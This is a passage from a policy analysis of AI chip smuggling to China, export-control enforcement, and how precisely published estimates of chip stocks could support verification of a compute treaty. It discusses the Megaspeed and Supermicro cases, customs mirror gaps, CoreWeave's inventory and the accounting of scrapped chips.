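The inquiry is still open. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to sell it American technology, and the government will normally refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity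 List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against the company.

Singapore's police began a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. A year later they found insufficient evidence of such offences against Megaspeed's former chief executive, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

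### Supermicro and the court record

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of one of its cofounders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom they accuse of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors had not named Supermicro or any of its other executives in the case. After the arrest, Supermicro began an internal investigation led by two directors (Gerut, 2026).

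The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI estimates would contain about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment explicitly alleges that only $510 million of servers went to China, all shipped in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that would be about 16,000 chips. But the indictment also alleges that most of what the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that China received between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers.

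Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used so many servers. If so, comparing its purchases with its data centre space would have raised suspicion, but an ordinary sales record contains only the purchases.

Most of the chips in the known cases rest on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Quantity in Epoch AI's list | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | About 80,000 chips, $2.5 billion | Cofounder pleaded not guilty |
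| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips, about $1.7 billion | Under investigation, no charges reported |
| Two Singapore cases | About 15,600 H100s, $390 million | Fraud charges in Singapore in 2025 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Company and owner pleaded guilty |

Hao Global's guilty pleas cover roughly 1% of the about 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's full list. The Hao Global prosecution was part of an operation in which authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. More verdicts should follow, but courts may not need to decide how many chips moved to determine whether particular people broke the law.

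### Comparing two countries' trade records

A legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's customs data and as an import in the other's. Analysts can look for unrecorded trade by comparing them:

mirror gap = imports recorded by the destination − exports recorded by the origin

The import value a destination country records is normally slightly higher than the export value the origin country records, because import values usually include freight and insurance and export values do not. A September 2026 Epoch AI analysis, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, found a much larger gap in server trade from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Freight and insurance at 10% of the export value would explain only $60 million of the $3.2 billion difference.

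Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. At about $31,000 a chip, the average implied by its Supermicro figures, $3.2 billion would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese customs data because selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to conceal them. The exporter in Malaysia, however, has a strong reason not to declare them.

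At least part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Both entries are correct, but the mirror gap grows by the full price of the server. To rule this out, an analyst would also have to trace the goods through Hong Kong's records.

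International customs codes add further uncertainty because they do not separate AI accelerators from other processors. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two codes as proxies, one for processors and controllers and one for a class of computer equipment that includes servers. World imports under the processor code were $304 billion in 2023, but the code also covers chips for phones, cars and household appliances. A 1% error in that total would be about as large as the gap between Malaysia and China. The server code, with imports of $35 billion, is more useful, but it includes machines without accelerators, and customs officers may classify similar servers under different codes. Adding the two categories would count some chips twice, once on their way to the server factory and again inside the finished server.

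Import figures alone cannot show whether chips are installed in a country or shipped onward. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier and up from $3.4 million in March 2023. If all of these exports had been AI servers at $31,000 a chip, Malaysia would have received about 60,000 accelerators that month. The country was building data centres at the time and may have installed every one, but confirming that would require counting the chips in Malaysia.

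C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked at individual transactions instead of national totals. Its September report (C4ADS 2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth a total of about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

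These amounts are much smaller than the others. At $31,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 430 chips, and their value is 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap that Epoch AI found in the Malaysian data. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. Its method has the advantage that others can check each shipment, whereas Epoch AI's gap is the difference between two large, uncertain totals. Neither result gives a reliable total for smuggling.

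### Three estimates of the total

To estimate the total number of smuggled chips, analysts have to guess how much smuggling left no public trace. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, simulated small purchases through resellers and large ones through cloud companies. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

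CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers might have been advertising the same chips, or chips they hoped to obtain once a customer had paid.

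Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used the CNAS figure as the starting point for a 2025 estimate. Epoch AI later made its own estimates for both years. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
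| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumed newer chip models. It assumed Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The general agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, and all three relied on much of the same journalism.

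Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e combines two models of the same flow. The diversion model starts from the cases in which chips allegedly left the legal supply chain. In simplified form it is

smuggled total = alleged quantity × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling that became public

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest went to China, the total is about 190,000. Epoch AI then assumes a median accuracy of 80% to allow for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves about 150,000. It also assumes that only about a quarter of all smuggling has been reported, which multiplies the total by four to about 610,000. The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

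Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its median partly on studies of tax evasion, where about 25% of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33% do. It reasons that smuggling should be easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That seems sensible, but the result is extremely sensitive to the detection rate. With the simplified inputs above, a rate of 10% implies about 1.5 million H100e.

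Epoch AI also gives two upper bounds for the detection rate, 80% in its main text and 60% in a note. The model probably uses 60%. If the distribution is log-normal, its median is the square root of the product of the lower and upper bounds. With a lower bound of 10%, an upper bound of 60% gives 24.5%, which is the median stated in the note, while 80% gives 28%. The choice of upper bound mainly affects the low end of the estimate. In the simplified calculation, a 60% rate implies about 250,000 H100e and an 80% rate about 190,000.

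Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any error in the underlying cases. If all the chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory in Malaysia turned up in a warehouse, the alleged quantity would fall by 111,000 H100e. The simplified estimate for China gave that case half weight, but because of the division it would still fall by about 175,000 H100e, or more than a quarter.

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At roughly the middle of the 2024 ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI divides by the share of chips that passes through vendors. Using the median share of 82% raises the total to about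 146,000. A few very large vendors could raise it much further. The Financial Times reported that one sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, and Epoch AI raised its upper limit for that period to allow for vendors of this size.

This model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, starts higher than either model's own interval because a low draw from one model is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. If the two models' errors were perfectly correlated, the combined interval would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. Some correlation seems likely, since five of the alleged cases appear in Epoch AI's evidence for both models.

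Smuggled chips add to a country's inventory but don't appear in its import records, so a verifier has to estimate how many there are. The published interval for chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100e wide. Even if every other figure in an account of China's chips were exact, the smallest detectable diversion would be 1.3 million H100e.

### Enforcement without declarations

Export controls give governments much less information than a treaty with declarations would. The United States can demand records from American sellers, but once servers are abroad it depends on other governments and on the buyers themselves. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and its home affairs ministry describes the American inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 as voluntary. Singapore's police, in turn, say that Supermicro gave them limited help and that they have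 asked the US authorities several times since July 2025 to secure the company's cooperation, with little result.

Enforcement is also short of staff and money. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the US export control agency had about $55 million a year for enforcement. CNAS recommended requiring companies to notify the agency of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would extend the record past the first buyer.

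An inspection can help only if someone follows it up. One order in Epoch AI's list, for 2,400 chips worth $120 million, was so large that Nvidia sent staff to see the equipment installed, but Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled. A visit establishes where a chip is on one day, and export controls usually don't involve a second visit or a closing inventory count.

The legal standard also differs. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person knowingly broke the law. Under a treaty with declarations, the country would have to explain a shortage of 50,000 chips, whoever was responsible, by showing inspectors the chips or evidence of what had happened to them. The Entity List is closer to the treaty standard because the government can act on a risk of diversion without proving that diversion occurred, but it penalises the company without finding the chips.

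A treaty would also account for chips in both the country that ships them and the country that receives them. If Malaysia and China had declared their stocks and 50,000 chips then moved secretly from Malaysia to China, Malaysia would be 50,000 chips short, and inspectors could search for the missing serial numbers in China. China would have to keep the chips out of its declared data centres to avoid a match.

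Smuggling is still an imperfect guide to how a treaty would fail. In the known cases, private companies and individuals allegedly deceived sellers and customs officers, and at least some of the governments involved wanted to catch them. A government that diverted its own chips would control the customs records and could delay inspectors. The mirror gap with Malaysia is visible only because China publishes import figures that it has no particular reason to falsify. A treaty that counted smuggled chips as violations would give China a reason to falsify those figures.

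## What is installed: deployment, failure and retirement records

Customs and sales records can show when a chip arrived in a country. To close the balance, a verifier also needs to know how many chips are still there at the end of the year and how many have failed or been scrapped in the meantime.

### What stands in for a count

No country has counted its AI chips, so analysts piece together a physical inventory from indirect evidence.

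| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Chips or capacity the company reports | Plans that never became installations |
| Power capacity | The most equipment a site can run | Empty racks, the mix of chip models |
| Building permits | What a developer intends to build | Whether anyone built or filled it |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Everything indoors |
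| Count on site | Chips present that day | Chips kept elsewhere |

Counts on site are rare, and Nvidia's disputed check of Megaspeed shows that a seller's own count may not settle much.

Companies often announce far more chips than they have installed. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 were running there by September 2025, and that the 400,000-chip phase was still unfinished in April 2026.

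There is not even indirect evidence of a full count for the largest owners. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle hold about 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity but rarely say how many chips they have bought. Epoch AI therefore divides Nvidia's sales among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's spending had grown. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips that year, so the change shifted roughly 90,000 chips from other owners' estimates to Meta's. A verifier could not use such a figure as a closing count, because it comes from the same sales records that the count is meant to test.

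### CoreWeave

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, publishes more than most such companies. Before going public in 2025, it disclosed how many graphics processors (GPUs) it had running at the end of each year and how much power its data centres could supply.

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 |
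| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 |

During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them H100s or H200s, and 290 MW of power, or 1,472 watts per GPU. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, and the rest goes to other server parts, network switches and similar equipment. Epoch AI checked the result against hardware specifications, which give 1,275 watts per GPU for the server and 1,454 with the other equipment included. The 1,454-watt total is about 1% below the CoreWeave figure.

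For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity every quarter but not its GPU count. Capacity rose by 490 MW, to 850 MW. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that it installed them between five weeks and three months after Nvidia recorded the sale. Epoch AI also estimated that each B200 needs 2,080 watts and each B300 needs 2,258. On these assumptions, 490 MW is enough for about 247,000 GPUs, bringing the total installed to about 497,000.

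CoreWeave also had chips waiting for data centres to open. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, including these, with a 90% interval from 507,000 to 534,000. That total implies about 23,000 GPUs in storage, but Epoch AI gives 79,000 in its description of the method. The larger number is roughly what CoreWeave would need for the whole first quarter of 2026, whereas Epoch AI assumes in its model that CoreWeave had bought only about 40% of those chips by the new year. Forty per cent of 79,000 is about 32,000, which would raise the total to 529,000, still within the interval.

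Because the interval is 27,000 GPUs wide, the smallest detectable diversion would be about 27,000 chips, or 5% of the fleet, even if Nvidia's records of its sales to CoreWeave were exact. At $37,200 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for early Blackwells, these chips would cost about $1 billion.

The true limit is probably higher, because the interval covers only errors in Nvidia's sales figures, the installation delay and the power Blackwells need. It does not account for CoreWeave having bought a different mix of chips from other buyers. If CoreWeave had bought only Blackwells in 2025, half B200s and half B300s, the 490 MW would power about 226,000 chips. That is 21,000 fewer than Epoch AI's estimate and below 237,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for the year's additions.

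Epoch AI also compared its estimate with CoreWeave's revenue. At assumed rental prices and 80% utilisation, the chips should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The two figures are close, but assuming 75% utilisation instead would cut the expected revenue by 6%, so this check could not reveal a 5% diversion.

A second check used Abilene, which Epoch AI estimates had 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026. Applied to CoreWeave's 850 MW, that ratio gives 734,000 H100e, 6% below Epoch AI's estimate of 781,000 for the installed chips. This agreement is partly luck, because Abilene's chips appear to be Blackwells, which deliver more computing per watt, while half of CoreWeave's fleet consists of older chips. In the CoreWeave model, the company's 2025 additions come to nearly 1,100 H100e per megawatt. Either Abilene had not yet installed chips for all of its power,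 or Blackwells need more power in practice than the model assumes. If Blackwells do need more power, CoreWeave may have tens of thousands fewer chips than estimated.

### How power misleads

A given amount of power can run many old chips or fewer new ones. CoreWeave's 490 MW would support 333,000 H100s or 217,000 B300s. At about 2.5 H100e each, the B300s together would have over 60% more computing capacity.

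Inventory estimates are less certain without chip counts like CoreWeave's. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, but not which chips it used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Using the watts per chip from the CoreWeave estimate, 1.9 GW would supply about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a B200. The interval is nearly as wide as that range, even though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes using Nvidia's sales mix to narrow down the chip models. OpenAI also rents most of its chips, some of them from CoreWeave, so adding the two companies' totals would count some chips twice.

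Overhead causes a different error. Epoch AI separates the power used by the GPUs, whole servers, all computing equipment and the entire facility, including cooling and lighting, and a published figure may refer to any of these. A US government-funded study cited by Epoch AI found that the ratio of facility power to computing power averaged 1.14 at specialised AI data centres in 2023 and 1.43 at American data centres in general. If a site draws 100 MW in total and contains only H100s, it can power about 59,600 of them at the lower ratio and about 47,500 at the higher ratio. Dividing 100 MW by the chip's rating of 700 watts would give 143,000.

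Chips in storage use no power, so methods based on electricity can't detect them. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Running them would take almost 900 MW, more than CoreWeave's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for xAI, the AI company that merged with SpaceX, also misses chips that aren't yet running. It counts chips mostly when xAI's two Memphis data centres bring them into operation, so it usually underestimates what the company owns.

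For detecting diversion, the most serious weakness is that power capacity does not fall when chips leave. If CoreWeave moved 30,000 GPUs to a secret site, its buildings could still supply 850 MW, and an estimate based on capacity would not change. Metered consumption would fall, but 30,000 H100s account for only about 44 MW, or 5% of the total. Slightly busier chips elsewhere in the fleet, or other equipment using the same amount of electricity, could make up the difference.

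### Failure and retirement

To estimate the computing capacity of all installed Nvidia chips, Epoch AI subtracts those that have probably failed. It assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Its estimate of the surviving capacity in early 2025 was 4 × 10²¹ operations per second when it changed the average to nine years, and 3 × 10²¹, about a quarter lower, when it used three years.

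The five-year average is a compromise between two sets of failure data. One covers 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer over six years, where each GPU averaged 2.9 years between failures. The other comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model, in which 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or one every nine years per GPU. Neither set covers Blackwells, and both figures probably understate how long chips last because many of these failures were not permanent.

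The timing of failures matters as much as the average rate. In a country with 1,000,000 chips, all one year old, only about 3,800 would have failed under Epoch AI's assumed distribution. At the constant rate seen in the Llama run, about 105,000 would have had at least one failure, though many of them could be repaired. A verifier who relied on published failure rates instead of operators' logs could therefore be wrong by tens of thousands of chips. The earlier national balance used a standard deviation of only 1,200 for failures, which presumes good logs.

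Owners also retire chips that still work. Epoch AI finds it harder to track clusters that close than clusters that open, and second-hand chips can appear in a new cluster while an old record still lists them. It argues that the effect is small because total capacity is growing fast. If capacity grows 2.3-fold a year and owners sell their chips after three years, second-hand chips should make up less than a twelfth of the total, since 2.3³ is about 12.

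Scrap records now have little effect on the totals, but they would matter more under an agreement that slowed chip production. At 1.5-fold growth, the same calculation gives up to 30%. If the stock stopped growing and chips lasted five years, a country with 10 million chips would write off about 2 million every year, making scrap one of the largest terms in the balance.

### A false claim of scrapping

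Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s. During the year 3,000 fail beyond repair and go to the shredder. The operator secretly moves another 5,000 to an undeclared site and reports all 8,000 as scrapped.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported scrap | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Book inventory | 97,000 | 92,000 |
| Closing count | 97,000 | 92,000 |
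| Inventory difference | 0 | 0 |

If diverted chips are recorded as scrapped, even a perfect count of the remaining chips would not reveal the false entry. A scrap rate of 8% is not obviously absurd either, because H100s in the Llama training run failed at a rate of 11% a year.

Comparing operators' scrap rates would make it riskier to overstate how many chips were scrapped. If similar data centres scrapped 3% of their chips a year on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a claim of 8% would be five standard deviations too high. But the comparison could reliably detect only overstatements of about 3,300 chips a year or more. An operator could overstate by less than that every year and blame a hot building or a bad batch of chips.

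To prove that failed chips had been destroyed, the operator would have to keep them in sealed storage until an inspector arrived. The inspector would match each chip's serial number to the original delivery, confirm that the chip was genuine, and watch a machine destroy its processor and memory. The chip would be removed from the inventory only after this. A recycling company's certificate would be weaker evidence, since the operator might have sent the company 3,000 chips and 5,000 pieces of worthless electronics.

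Confirming a failed chip's identity is the hardest step. A working chip can report an electronic identifier, but a dead one may not respond, so an operator could put the labels of working chips on dead chips bought elsewhere. To prevent this, the manufacturer could record physical features of each chip that are difficult to copy, or examine the failed chips itself. When a chip is returned under warranty, its serial number should stay on the books until the manufacturer confirms its arrival, and the replacement should be added as a new chip.

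Inspectors could catch a crude fraud without examining every chip. If the operator above could produce only 3,000 of the 8,000 chips, the chance that ten chosen at random would all be among them is about 1 in 18,000. Inspectors would have to check the chips before they are shredded, because nobody can read a serial number from fragments.

### Owners and locations

Most published data assign chips to companies, but a national inventory needs the country where each chip sits. Epoch AI leaves location out of its ownership database and notes that a company based in one country may build data centres in another. At Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, two other companies own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. The same arrangement could easily involve three countries.

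Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) found the same split across the wider AI industry. They divide the supply chain into 137 possible positions. Swiss companies are linked to nine, but only one of these involves activity on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four. They caution that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity.

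For AI chips, ownership and location can give similar totals for different reasons.

| Share of computing capacity | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by companies, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Acquired by country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

The two American figures, 71% and 72%, cover different chips. The 71% is based on Epoch AI's ownership data. It includes chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle keep abroad, but omits chips owned by CoreWeave and xAI. The 72% is based on customs and production records.

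The two measures differ by a factor of two for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes smuggled chips from the ownership figure. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of about 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share to roughly 8%, and the different dates may explain some of the remaining gap. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Excluding them is correct for a national inventory, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

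China's share also depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing capacity, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

Suppose an American company owns 1,000,000 chips and reports that 20% are abroad. If the error in that share has a standard deviation of five percentage points, this company alone gives the American total a standard deviation of 50,000 chips. The smallest detectable diversion is then about 165,000 chips, even if the company and the verifier both know exactly how many chips the company owns. An error in the foreign share would create a shortage in one country's account and a surplus in another's. Comparing the two accounts could expose the error, but only if both countries were part of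 the agreement.

Analysts know far more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are, and Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world total at identified data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten give the total in chips, but the unit is probably H100 equivalents (H100e), because China's share of the total is 5.5%, which is close to its share of company-owned computing capacity and far below its share of chips. If so, Epoch AI had located about 3 million of 20.2 million H100e. It confirmed the sites from permits, company documents and satellite images, but did not count the chips inside.

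Other public lists also cover only part of the stock. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts 460,904 Hopper chips in the clusters it tracks, about 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia says it shipped outside China. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* covers over 500 clusters and supercomputers but withholds the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications. A verifier could use it to estimate China's capacity, but not to choose a building to inspect.

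## What published chip stock estimates imply

A verifier starting work today would have no national chip accounts to check and would have to use outsiders' estimates of how many chips each country has acquired as the book inventory. If inspectors could count the surviving chips exactly, the smallest shortfall they could detect with a 95% chance of detection and a 5% false alarm rate would equal the full width of the analysts' 90% interval. A shortfall in a country's first count would point to omitted chips, while a shortfall in a later count would point to diverted ones. The detection limit is the same for both as long as the outside estimate is the best record available.

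### The world total and the missing million

Two further checks support reading Koopmanschap and Barten's world total of 20.2 million "chips" as H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The 15.7 million traced to named companies can also be rebuilt from Epoch AI's H100e figures for the end of 2025.

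| Owner | H100e |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (71% of 20.2 million) | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave, including chips in storage | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Total | 15.7 million |

The other 4.5 million H100e consist of 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of this could also be traced, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that million, equivalent to only about 400,000 Blackwell chips, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

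They don't show how they got from 4.5 million to one million, but Epoch AI's notes on the smaller owners allow a rough check. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European companies of its kind combined, so those 15 should have at most 0.85 million. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a loose term for national computing projects outside the United States. If these projects also received 15% of the 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold, at two H100e each, they got about 1.35 million H100e.

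Subtracting all three from 3.36 million H100e leaves about 1.0 million with no known owner or category of owner. This is a reasonable guess, though towards the low end, because many sovereign projects belong to companies that rent out chips, and some of these companies may be counted twice if they are also among CoreWeave's 15 rivals. With the greatest possible overlap, 1.9 million would be left.

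A hidden cluster could still be larger than that, because chips are traced only to their owners. Google could move some of its TPUs to an unlisted building and they would still count as traced. About 17 million H100e have no known address. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips did not come from the largest customers' purchases, which would place them among the 3.36 million. The top of its range for smuggling into China is 1.6 million H100e.

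The total is also too uncertain to support a bound of one million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone is almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Even if every other figure were exact, a perfect count of the world's chips would not reliably reveal a loss of TPUs smaller than 1.4 million H100e. The Oracle double-counting that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 had added about a million H100e to the same category from which Koopmanschap and Barten derive their bound.

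Combining Epoch AI's intervals for separate chip models and quarters into a world interval requires an assumption about how their errors are related. The smallest detectable diversion depends heavily on that assumption.

| Assumption about the 20.2 million H100e | Smallest detectable diversion |
|---|---|
| Only the TPU estimate is uncertain | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia's total also has a sigma of 7%, independent of the TPU error | 3.0 million |
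| Every estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, all in the same direction | 16.8 million |

Epoch AI's model fell 7% short of Nvidia's own disclosure, measured in H100e. A single error is weak evidence for a standard deviation, but it at least comes from a comparison with real sales. Applying 7% to the 11.6 million H100e that Nvidia disclosed gives a sigma of 0.81 million and a limit of 2.7 million. Combining that limit with the 1.4 million for TPUs gives 3.0 million. Epoch AI describes the factor of 1.5 as typical of its separate intervals. Errors in different designers' chips probably cancel to some extent, so 16.8 million is an extreme case. About 3 million, or 15% of the stock, seems the most useful working figure.

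A world count would also have to include chips in warehouses. Epoch AI assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to use, and estimates that only about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would therefore count about 4 million H100e fewer than were sold, even if nobody had diverted any.

A million H100e is probably too high an estimate of what someone could physically hide, though. A single site that size would be larger than any AI data centre known in mid-2026, when Epoch AI put the largest at roughly 700,000 H100e and 1.1 GW. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves think even 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal in one place. A hidden million would more likely be spread across many small sites or stored in boxes.

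### China

The most detailed public estimate for China is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026. It adds up four sources of computing capacity, all in H100e.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 1,151,500 |
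| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |

China's inventory should not include the rented chips. They are in Malaysia and other countries, which should count them in their own inventories, and an inspector in China would not find them. An agreement might still need to restrict their use through the host countries.

Each interval is 3.29 sigma wide, so the widths of independent estimates combine in the same way as their sigmas. For legal imports and Chinese-made chips, in thousands of H100e,

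√(175² + 540²) = 568

If China had no smuggled chips, the smallest detectable diversion would therefore be about 570,000 H100e. It is fairly safe to assume the two errors are independent, because ChinaTalk's uncertainty about legal imports comes mostly from how many A100s, an older Nvidia chip, China bought before the 2022 export controls, while its uncertainty about Chinese chips comes mostly from how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e.

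Adding the smuggled chips more than doubles the limit:

√(175² + 540² + 1,151.5²) = 1,284

The result is about 1.3 million H100e, or 70% of the 1.82 million sum of the three central estimates. Smuggling accounts for four-fifths of the variance. If a verifier had perfect records of every legal import and every Chinese-made chip, the limit would fall only to 1.15 million.

Epoch AI's slightly later estimate of smuggling, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, has a wider interval and raises the limit to 1.4 million. Other assumptions about the errors change the limit further.

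| Assumption, using ChinaTalk's intervals | Smallest detectable diversion |
|---|---|
| Smuggling error has a correlation of −0.5 with the other two combined | 1.0 million |
| All three errors independent | 1.3 million |
| Independent, allowing for skew | 1.4 million |
| Smuggling error has a correlation of +0.5 with the other two combined | 1.5 million |
| All three errors perfectly correlated | 1.9 million |

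A negative correlation is plausible because Chinese companies that cannot get enough Huawei chips have more reason to buy smuggled ones. A positive correlation is also plausible, because analysts who rely on the same press reports may overestimate or underestimate everything together. ChinaTalk's interval for all four sources, 1.8 to 4.8 million, implicitly assumes an extreme positive correlation, since its ends are the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. The true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so it is probably too wide for a 90% interval.

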